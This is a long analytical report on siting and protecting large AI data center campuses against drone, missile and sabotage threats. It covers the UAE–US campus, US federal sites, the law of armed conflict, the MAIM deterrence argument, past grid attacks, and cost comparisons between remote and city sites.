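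Construction has continued. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of computing capacity, are finished and entering final testing. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported the same milestone on 8 December. Those buildings provide 4 percent of the planned 5 gigawatts, so the UAE can still choose different sites for most of the project.

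Splitting the campus would protect it from drones better than a wide setback on the original site, because Iran would have to hit several places to destroy it all, though all of them would still be within Iran's range.

Officials are considering putting some halls inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The UAE's mountains are in the north and north-east, closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so halls there would have less warning of an attack but much better cover. The better cover probably outweighs the shorter warning if a hall is under enough rock and its cooling and power equipment isn't left exposed outside.

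The UAE's government is designing interceptors and jammers into the project. An American site owner can't easily get that protection, because private owners generally aren't allowed to stop a drone at all. But an American campus far from any hostile state has much less need for these defenses.

### Government land in the United States

The US Department of Energy owns large sites where it once made material for nuclear weapons. In 2025, it listed 16 sites that could host AI data centers, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). The table gives the latest reported status of four of its sites.

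| Site | Developer | Plan | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, with OpenAI as tenant | 10 gigawatts, up to 17 buildings | November: county seeking comments on proposed terms, no final agreement |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield | 1.8 gigawatts | July: developer chosen, completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | Data center with 2 gigawatts of its own generation | July: developer chosen to negotiate a lease |
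| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Two possible sites | August: department not accepting the proposals it had invited |

Portsmouth is the largest of these projects. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported the lease in August. Shillcock (2026), in *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*, described a six-year construction project that also involves Nvidia. Draft terms published by Pike County (2026) put the number of buildings at 17. If they shared the 10 gigawatts equally, each would use about 590 megawatts, more than half the computing power of the largest campus operating today, and losing one would reduce the site's capacity by about 6 percent.

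*Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the lease at Savannah River would come in phases. An offer of federal land may not lead to a data center. At Oak Ridge, for example, the Department of Energy promoted two sites in October 2025, then turned its attention to Ohio and Kentucky, according to Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

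The armed forces have offered land as well. A July 2025 executive order required the Defense Department to find suitable sites on its bases and lease them competitively. That October, the Air Force invited proposals for about 3,100 acres (1,250 hectares) on five bases, where private companies would build and run data centers.

The government gives mainly practical reasons, rather than security, for using this land. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) recommends Paducah for its transmission lines, water, fibre and available land. Officials also want to build faster and get around local opposition, according to a news report quoted in SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Any security benefit therefore depends on the terms of the lease and where the data halls are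 built.

**Buffers.** The Paducah site covers about 3,550 acres (14.4 square kilometres). If it were square, a building in the middle would be 1.9 kilometres from the boundary, far more than protection from a truck bomb requires. But the data center will occupy only part of the site, and the department expects to be cleaning up contamination there until 2065, 34 years after the campus is due to open. Demolition crews and their trucks may be working inside the buffer for decades. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) used permit applications to show that the Portsmouth project is spreading onto private land around the old plant. Halls on that land wouldn't have the federal site as a buffer on every side.

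**Guards.** A military base already has a fence, gates and armed police around the clock, so help is close even at a remote site. A tenant gets that help only if the base's guards have agreed to respond to its alarms. The commander may need those guards elsewhere in a wider emergency, so the tenant would still want some of its own.

**Airspace.** Since 2017, the Federal Aviation Administration has banned most drone flights below 400 feet over many military bases and several nuclear sites, including Savannah River. More usefully, the Defense and Energy Departments had legal authority to stop drones at certain facilities well before local police did. That authority is limited to specified facilities and missions, so a tenant should get written confirmation that it covers its data halls.

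### Does a base make a campus a more lawful target?

Under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers may strike only military objectives. These are objects whose nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Attackers must also call off a strike if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards both rules as customary law that binds every state.

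Whether a commercial data center is a military objective depends more on its use than its location, so renting land on a base isn't enough to make it one. A data center used to plan air strikes or run military communications could be a lawful target even in the middle of a city, while one on a base that is used only to answer consumers' questions probably wouldn't be. Iran's Revolutionary Guard was making an argument about use when it said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

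Rezaei instead spoke of causing an economic crisis and damaging American families' investments. Under the usual reading of the rule, economic harm alone is not a military advantage. The United States reads the rule more broadly and treats some industries that sustain a war effort as military objectives, so an enemy could cite that reading to justify an attack on the United States.

Building on a military base puts a campus in more danger, even if the campus isn't a lawful target, because the runway or command post next door may be. A missile aimed at the runway can miss and hit the campus, and an attacker may accept some damage to the campus as incidental. In a country at peace, this risk may be smaller than the benefit of guards and controlled airspace. In the Gulf, where Iran has already fired at bases, the risk is a good reason to build somewhere else.

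A company can strengthen its legal position by keeping military work in a separate building, or preferably at another site. If military and civilian work share a hall, an attacker can argue that the whole building contributes to military action. Separation helps only against an enemy that cares about the law and knows which building is which.

### What *Superintelligence Strategy* says about strikes and location

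Some writers expect states to attack AI data centers because of what the AI itself could do. The best-known version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI).

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. A state that controlled it might dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Rivals would see both outcomes as threats to their survival, so they would try to disable the project before it succeeded. If every state knows this, none will make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the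 nuclear age, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

They describe responses that escalate from spying to hidden sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical strikes are "likely unnecessary" because sabotage is easier, but also say that above-ground data centers can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Burying a campus would take three to five times as long as building a standard one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still compromise it.

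They advise building large AI data centers in remote areas, an idea borrowed from the Cold War, when the superpowers put missile silos far from big cities. If a rival attacked, they write, "that action would not put cities into the crossfire".

The purpose is to protect the neighbours, and it does not protect the campus. Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a government superintelligence project in a desert compound would be easy to see by satellite and open to a pre-emptive attack. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centers, because a well-protected project could frighten rivals into acting early. An owner who wants a campus to survive, however, wants it fortified. The UAE's plans for underground halls and interceptors would serve that goal, but in the paper's terms they would be destabilizing if the site trained the most advanced models.

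### Would a remote campus be easier to attack?

Distance from cities reduces the harm an attack would do to the public, but it could also make a strike easier to order. A leader who expects few civilian deaths faces less outrage and less risk of a large retaliation, and can more easily meet the legal requirement that civilian harm not be excessive.

Remoteness could make a strike on a campus more likely but less deadly. The two effects can be compared by multiplying the yearly chance of a strike by the number of people it would kill. Suppose a strike on a campus beside a city has a 0.1 percent chance each year and would kill 200 people, while a strike on a remote campus would kill 20. If remoteness made a strike three times as likely, expected deaths would still fall from 0.2 a year to 0.06, though the owner's chance of losing the campus would triple. Remoteness would increase expected deaths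 only if it made a strike more than ten times as likely.

The numbers are invented, but they show that the public and the owner can want different things. Building next to homes to discourage an attack is not a respectable way for an owner to resolve that difference. The law of armed conflict forbids states to use civilians to shield military objectives and requires them, where feasible, to avoid placing such objectives in or near densely populated areas.

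There is little evidence that nearby civilians deter attackers. Russia and Ukraine both struck data centers in or near cities in 2026, and Iran hit two in the UAE. Those attacks used drones with fairly small warheads during wars already under way, so a leader considering the first missile strike on another nuclear power might be more cautious.

Many people would still work at a remote campus. Pike County's draft terms for the Portsmouth site mention about 2,500 permanent jobs, and the Energy Department expects 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones at Paducah. A remote campus can also endanger civilians if it draws its electricity from a plant that serves a city, because an attack on the plant would cut off the city's power too. A campus with its own power plant fits the paper's aim better, as long as nearby towns don't come to depend on that plant.

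### Critics of the argument

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, whereas a strike under MAIM would come first, against a state that hadn't attacked anyone and might have nuclear weapons. Leaders could well decide that a rival's AI lead was less dangerous than the war they might start by bombing its data centers.

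Political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that satellites can show how big a campus is but not how close its researchers are to a breakthrough. A rival could therefore miss the decisive moment or attack because of a false alarm.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics by arguing that deterrence, despite its uncertainties, is better than the alternatives. The original paper also anticipates some of the objections. It proposes that states agree in advance what each step on the escalation ladder means, prefer cyberattacks to bombs, and allow inspections so they don't have to guess what rivals are doing. These are sensible ways to lower the risk of a mistake, but rivals would have to cooperate on them while threatening to sabotage each other.

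Splitting a training run between distant sites also complicates the argument. A single strike might stop a project housed on one campus, but if the project can carry on after losing a site, an attacker has to hit many data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues place such broad attacks on the top rung of their escalation ladder, alongside wider hostilities. Spreading out would therefore protect the owner by making a successful attack much more dangerous for the attacker. It could also persuade a nervous rival to act earlier, while the project was still in one place.

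The attacks of 2026 don't settle the matter, because neither Iran nor Ukraine claimed to be stopping a dangerous AI project. If states begin to think as the paper predicts, what a campus is used for could matter as much as where it is. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to distinguish data centers that only serve consumers from those building destabilising AI, so that rivals leave the first kind alone. A company that trains its most advanced models in the same halls that serve its customers would find it hard to prove that its campus is the first kind.

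## What does distance cost in power access, time and money?

Land, fences and guards cost little compared with a gigawatt campus, but delay is expensive. A finished $40 billion campus without electricity costs its owner about $600 million a month, several times the cost of 20 years of guards. Security can therefore rarely justify a remote site that gets power months later than the alternatives, unless a hostile state is a serious threat.

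### Why access to power decides most sites

Developers typically ask for a gigawatt within two years, but the grid usually takes longer to supply it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, quotes Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, who ranks power among the top five obstacles to building American data centers, and probably first. Burke expects 50 to 60 percent of projects to miss the one-to-two-year timeline companies hope for.

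The best national data on waiting times cover power plants rather than data centers. Plants that began operating in 2025 had typically waited more than three years for a connection agreement and more than five years in all, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures reported by the American Public Power Association. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5. A data center doesn't join the queue for power plants, but it has to wait if the grid can't supply it until new plants open. Bank of America expects data center demand to outgrow planned utility capacity by more than 100 gigawatts through 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*).

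Equipment also takes years to arrive. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), lists waits of two to three years for transformers and five for gas turbines. A site with a working substation and spare capacity can save an owner years, so few owners would give up such a site for a wider setback elsewhere.

Some utilities now offer a faster but less reliable connection. In PJM, the grid that covers all or part of 13 eastern states, a large data center that wants full service would probably have to wait for every necessary network upgrade. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes a new interim service that lets a data center start earlier if it accepts interruptions. Lutz (2026) reports in *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW* that the contract for OpenAI's planned 3.2-gigawatt campus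 near Savannah, Georgia, includes 1 gigawatt of flexible demand to help the utility at peak times. That flexibility could also help after an attack, because a campus that can cut its demand by almost a third has a better chance of keeping the rest running on a damaged supply.

The rules for connecting large users to the grid may improve. In June 2026 FERC, the federal energy regulator, told six regional grid operators to justify or reform theirs. The orders don't change any operator's terms by themselves, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, so an owner choosing land now can't count on a shorter wait.

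Few large AI data centers are built far from cities. Of the 21 under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, IEA, 2026). High-capacity power lines, fibre and construction workers are easier to find near a city.

### What a gigawatt costs, and what a month is worth

Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that a typical AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computer hardware. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, which includes cooling. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50 to $60 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. The estimates differ partly because they count different generations of chips. *What's really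 slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) puts the expected cost of the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at well over $40 billion.

The cost of a delay depends mainly on whether the owner has already bought the chips. In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that a data center with 1 gigawatt of server power costs $8.5 billion a year. Most of this is for the chips and buildings, spread over their useful lives. Electricity costs about $0.6 billion at the model's prices, so an idle data center still costs about $7.9 billion a year. At $44 billion per gigawatt, a $40 billion campus has about 0.9 gigawatts of server power. Leaving it idle costs about $600 million a month, or $20 million a day.

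An owner who learns of the delay early can order the chips later and lose mainly the profit from the months of delay. Nobody outside the companies knows how large that profit is, and competition may make the loss larger than it looks. The record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, so a campus planned to match the record at opening would have less than a third of the record capacity if it opened a year late.

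### Memphis, Abilene and rural Louisiana

Three campuses show how much a data center's surroundings can vary. Colossus 2 was a project of Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, and Hyperion belongs to Meta. The dates in the table come from Epoch AI's November 2025 projections and the companies' reported construction starts.

| | Colossus 2 | Stargate Abilene | Hyperion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Memphis, a city of more than 600,000 people | Edge of a city of about 130,000 | Farmland in north-east Louisiana, about 140 km from the nearest city of 100,000 |
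| Main power sources | Gas turbines, batteries and the grid | Grid and its own gas plant | Grid, with new gas plants built by the utility |
| Projected construction time | 12 months to 1 gigawatt | About 2 years to 1 gigawatt | About 3 years to the first phase |

The most remote campus is the slowest, but three sites are too few to show that remoteness is the cause. In Memphis, xAI started with an existing warehouse and brought in turbines instead of waiting for the grid to supply all its power. Hyperion started on open fields, and its utility has to build power plants for it. A remote site also has fewer neighbours to object. In Memphis, residents of nearby neighbourhoods objected to the turbines' exhaust, and civil rights groups took legal action.

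Across the sites Epoch AI tracked, reaching 1 gigawatt took between 1 and 3.6 years. Epoch AI counts from the start of land clearing or construction, so a company that spent three years negotiating for power before then can still appear fast.

Abilene shows that a campus can be far from the largest cities and still close to high-capacity power lines. For an owner who wants both distance and speed, the most promising land is probably beside an existing rural power plant or large substation.

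### How remoteness moves the risk outside the fence

A campus 60 kilometres from the nearest strong point on the grid depends on 60 kilometres of power line that its guards can't patrol. If accidents and vandalism are equally likely on every kilometre, that line is six times as likely to fail as a 10-kilometre one. The campus owner usually doesn't own the line and has to rely on the utility to watch and repair it.

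A second power line helps if it follows a different route and ends at a different substation. Two lines on the same towers protect against an electrical fault on one, but a fire or a fallen tower can disable both. Fibre links also need separate routes. A city site may have a dozen routes out, while a rural site may have two companies selling capacity in the same trench, so the owner should ask for route maps before signing.

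Gas is hard to store in the quantities a campus needs. A 1-gigawatt plant running at 50 percent efficiency burns about 4.5 million cubic metres of gas a day, and nearly all of it has to arrive by pipeline as the plant uses it. Pipelines are mostly underground, which protects them from storms and leaves them less exposed than overhead power lines, but a rural campus may have only one.

In peacetime, damage outside the fence is more likely to interrupt the campus than to destroy it. The Congressional Research Service's 2015 report *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* found that utilities repair damaged transmission towers fairly quickly. Large transformers are a bigger problem because manufacturers build most of them to order. One 345-kilovolt unit weighed 435 tons, and the United States had fewer than 20 railcars able to carry 500 tons or more. Delivery took 5 to 16 months in 2010 and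 now takes two to three years, which makes a spare much more valuable.

### Attacks on power supplies in California, North Carolina and Berlin

In April 2013, gunmen fired on a substation at Metcalf, California, for nearly 19 minutes. They disabled 17 large transformers and caused more than $15 million in damage, according to ASIS International's *Utility Attacks* (2014). The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power and having nearby plants generate more, but repairs took almost a month, the Los Angeles Times (2014) reported.

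The attack led to a mandatory security standard for important transmission substations, which FERC approved in November 2014. The standard doesn't cover the smaller substations that distribute power locally. In December 2022, attackers damaged two of those in Moore County, North Carolina, and cut power to 45,000 customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Physical Security* (2023) found that the sites had little physical security.

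Metcalf was the larger attack on equipment, but Moore County had the blackout because power could not reach its customers another way. A campus at the end of a single line has the same weakness, however well its owner protects the substation inside the fence. The federal standard may not cover that substation, because it applies only to companies that own transmission equipment above certain voltages.

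Berlin has had two serious attacks in a short time. In September 2025, damage to electricity pylons left about 50,000 people in the south-east of the city without power for two and a half days, according to DKKV, a German disaster-prevention association. The outage also affected the Adlershof technology park.

The second attack, on 3 January 2026, was worse. A fire on a cable bridge cut power to about 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses in south-west Berlin within 42 minutes. Engineers restored everyone's power within 100 hours, reconnecting the last customers through a temporary high-voltage line, according to *Steglitz-Zehlendorf* (2026) by the grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin. The operator expected permanent repairs to take until the end of 2026 and work on extra cable connections to continue until 2030. The outage was Berlin's longest since 1945, according to *Consequences of the Berlin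 blackout* (2026) by OSW, a Polish research institute.

The far-left group Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility for the January attack. According to OSW, the group also set fire to a transmission tower in 2024, cutting power to Tesla's factory near Berlin. The Tesla case is the closest parallel to an attack on an AI campus, because the attackers stopped work at a large private site without entering it.

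Berlin's customers lost power despite being in a dense city, because many of their cables crossed the same bridge. Ordinary backup would not have been enough for a large campus, since running 1 gigawatt on diesel for 100 hours takes about 27 million litres, or some 900 tanker loads. More realistically, an owner can store enough fuel to run cooling, security and a small part of the computing, and can save the state of any training run before shutting down the rest.

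### What on-site generation solves, and what it adds

A campus with its own power plant can start operating before the grid can supply it and keep running when a distant power line fails. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. About a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building.

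The IEA doubts that on-site gas is always faster, because turbines are scarce. On-site gas is also expensive, since a reliable supply takes 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the campus uses. The extra capacity is needed because turbines need maintenance and sometimes break, and because the power demand of AI servers can swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second. Batteries can smooth those swings, but they are another fire hazard to keep away from the data halls.

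The extra generators also provide some protection. With 30 percent more capacity than it needs, a campus can lose 23 percent of its generators and still run at full load, and with 70 percent more it can lose 41 percent. This works only if the generators are far enough apart that one explosion or fire can't disable most of them, and if none are already out for repair. Putting them all in one yard saves pipe and cable but removes much of the protection.

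On-site gas also brings large quantities of fuel and hot machinery onto the campus. The turbines need some standoff from the fence and the halls, and a replacement may take years to arrive. The campus then depends on the pipeline for energy from outside. Having both a gas plant and a grid connection is probably best, because a single accident is unlikely to stop both, but an owner who builds the plant to avoid waiting for the grid will have only the plant at first.

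Solar power would remove most of the need for a pipeline. Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, proposes supplying a campus with about 90 percent solar power and 10 percent gas, with batteries and no grid connection. For 500 megawatts, the panels would cover 19.7 square miles (51 square kilometres). If the land were square and the halls stood in the middle, the halls would be about 3.5 kilometres from the boundary. An attacker would have to damage many panels to reduce the power supply much.

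Such a site would have 29 kilometres of fence, and its batteries and gas generators would still be concentrated in small areas. Reinhardt also expects the control systems to attract hackers, because the devices that run solar farms and batteries use insecure communications. As of August 2025, Reinhardt knew of no data center running this way.

### What the security measures cost

AI companies don't publish what they spend on guards, land or hardening, so the next table gives rough estimates based on assumed prices. It compares each cost with the $20 million a day that an idle $40 billion campus costs.

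| Measure | Assumed price | Total | Same as an idle campus for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 hectares for a 200-metre setback, near a city | $600,000 per hectare | $58 million | 3 days |
| The same land in the countryside | $25,000 per hectare | $2.4 million | 3 hours |
| Second fibre route, 100 km | $60,000 per km | $6 million | 7 hours |
| Second power line, 60 km | $2.5 million per km | $150 million | 8 days |
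| 30 guards for 20 years | $150,000 each per year | $90 million | 5 days |
| Thick concrete roofs on ten halls | $20 million per hall | $200 million | 10 days |
| One spare large transformer | $15 million | $15 million | 18 hours |

Even if the real prices are twice as high, each measure costs less than a month of idleness. The spare transformer looks like the best value. If losing a transformer idled a quarter of the campus until a replacement arrived, the idle chips and buildings would cost $5 million a day. A spare would pay for itself in three days, and the wait for a new one is two years or more.

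These measures become expensive when they delay construction. A thicker roof may add little to the schedule if engineers include it from the start, but if it forces them to redesign the foundations, the months of delay could cost more than the concrete. Similarly, an owner can buy a wide strip of farmland for very little as part of the original purchase, but negotiating with ten more landowners might delay the whole project.

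**Insurance** can pay for some of the damage from an attack, but it is least dependable when the attacker is a hostile state. Ordinary commercial property policies usually exclude war. American insurers have to offer businesses terrorism cover, and the federal government shares very large losses, but a strike by another country's armed forces might count as war instead. An owner should ask in advance how the policy would treat an attack by a drone that nobody admits to launching.

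Specialist policies can cover war damage on land, though insurers tend to raise their prices or withdraw once fighting starts. At an assumed annual premium of 0.05 percent, full cover for a $40 billion campus would cost $20 million a year, if insurers were willing to take that much risk at one address. A payout would not make replacement chips arrive any sooner. After the October strikes, Yandex faced a wait of up to six months for servers.

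### Two invented sites compared

Suppose a company can build the same $40 billion campus, with a 200-metre setback, near a city or in the countryside. The company plans to use the site for 20 years and replaces its chips as they age, so the campus keeps its value. The calculation ignores inflation and interest, and every input below is an assumption.

| Input | Near a city | Remote |
|---|---|---|
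| Price of land per hectare | $600,000 | $25,000 |
| Two power lines, total length | 10 km | 120 km |
| Two fibre routes, total length | 20 km | 200 km |
| Guards employed | 30 | 60 |
| Yearly chance of losing the whole campus | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Opening date | On time | 6 months late |
| Profit lost per month of delay | $100 million | $100 million |

The company knows about the delay early enough to postpone buying the chips, so it loses profit but doesn't pay for idle hardware. With the same unit prices as in the table of security measures, the 20-year costs are:

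| Cost over 20 years | Near a city | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Land for the setback | $58 million | $2 million |
| Power lines | $25 million | $300 million |
| Fibre | $1 million | $12 million |
| Guards | $90 million | $180 million |
| Average loss from destruction | $240 million | $160 million |
| Delay | $0 | $600 million |
| Total | $414 million | $1,254 million |

The remote site cuts the yearly chance of total loss by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth $4 million a year for a $40 billion campus:

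$40 billion × 0.0001 = $4 million

Over 20 years that comes to $80 million, or about 24 days of lost profit. The remote site's other costs are $920 million higher, so it would have to cut the yearly risk by about 0.115 percentage points to break even. It can't do that here, because the city site's total yearly risk is only 0.03 percent.

If the delay came as a surprise after the chips had arrived, it would cost $3.6 billion instead of $600 million. Breaking even would then require a risk reduction of 0.49 percentage points a year.

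The opening dates matter more than any other input. If the remote site opened six months *earlier* because it stood beside a power plant with spare capacity, it would be $360 million cheaper than the city site over 20 years, and the company would get the security benefit at no extra cost. Faster access to power may be the most common reason AI campuses are built far from cities, and choosing a site for that reason is not evidence that the company was worried about attacks.

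The example counts only total losses. A small attack that stops the campus for a week is more likely than a total loss, and a remote site's long power lines could make such an attack even more likely. Counting these interruptions would probably increase the city site's advantage, unless the remote campus had its own generators.

### When the enemy is a state

The risk of attack by a hostile state can be large enough to outweigh the cost of a delay. Suppose a campus within range of the state's drones has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, and one in a distant region has a 0.1 percent chance. Choosing the distant site would reduce expected losses by $360 million a year, or $7.2 billion over 20 years, which is enough to cover the cost of leaving the finished campus idle for a year.

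The company has to move the campus hundreds of kilometres to get this benefit. Moving it 60 kilometres out of a city would leave it within range of the same weapons and might put it further from the city's air defences.

The loss could also exceed $40 billion. A war that destroyed one campus might damage others and interrupt the supply of chips, so the company might be unable to rebuild for some time at any price.

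### When the harm falls on others

A company has less reason to prevent harm to others than harm to itself. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and use them for cyberattacks that cost the public $100 billion, while the company loses $2 billion in business. Suppose also that a security measure costing $20 million a year would cut the yearly chance of this theft by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $2 million a year to the company, so the company would see it as a waste of money. It is worth $102 million a year to the company and the public combined, about five times its cost.

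These numbers are invented too, and nobody knows how much harm stolen weights would do. But whatever the exact figures, the gap between private and public benefit exists whenever most of the damage falls on people who neither own the company nor have a contract with it.

This is a stronger argument for more security than for more distance, since most ways of stealing weights don't require the thief to come near the site.

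A town that shares a power supply with the campus also bears some of the risk. The campus owner has little reason to pay for a separate supply unless the utility or the local government requires one.

### Do companies spend too little on location?

The history of the electricity industry gives some support to Stein's complaint that companies leave the cost of an attack out of their calculations. Before 2014, American grid owners mainly guarded against vandals and copper thieves, according to ASIS International, although their equipment was valuable and slow to replace. There was no mandatory standard until the Metcalf attack prompted one, and local substations were still easy to damage nine years later.

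Competition could have a similar effect on AI companies. Each may want better protection but fear losing six months to a rival. Limited liability adds to the problem because a company can't lose more than it owns. Its lenders, its customers and the public bear the rest of a very large loss.

In the companies' defence, a company with $40 billion at stake in one place has a strong reason to protect it. The calculation for the two invented sites suggests that a sensible owner would still choose the city site if it opened earlier. There is no public record of an attack destroying an AI campus in a country at peace. If the threat grows, a company can add guards, cages and spare equipment, though it can't easily add land.

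In peaceful countries, the companies' apparent judgement about distance from cities is probably right. They are easier to fault if they skip cheap measures that don't delay opening, such as a spare transformer or a second line on a separate route, because skipping those saves very little. Whether companies do skip them is mostly unknown. They are most likely to spend too little on preventing theft, because others would bear much of the harm. A government that wanted to correct this would achieve more by regulating how companies protect model weights than by requiring a minimum distance from cities.
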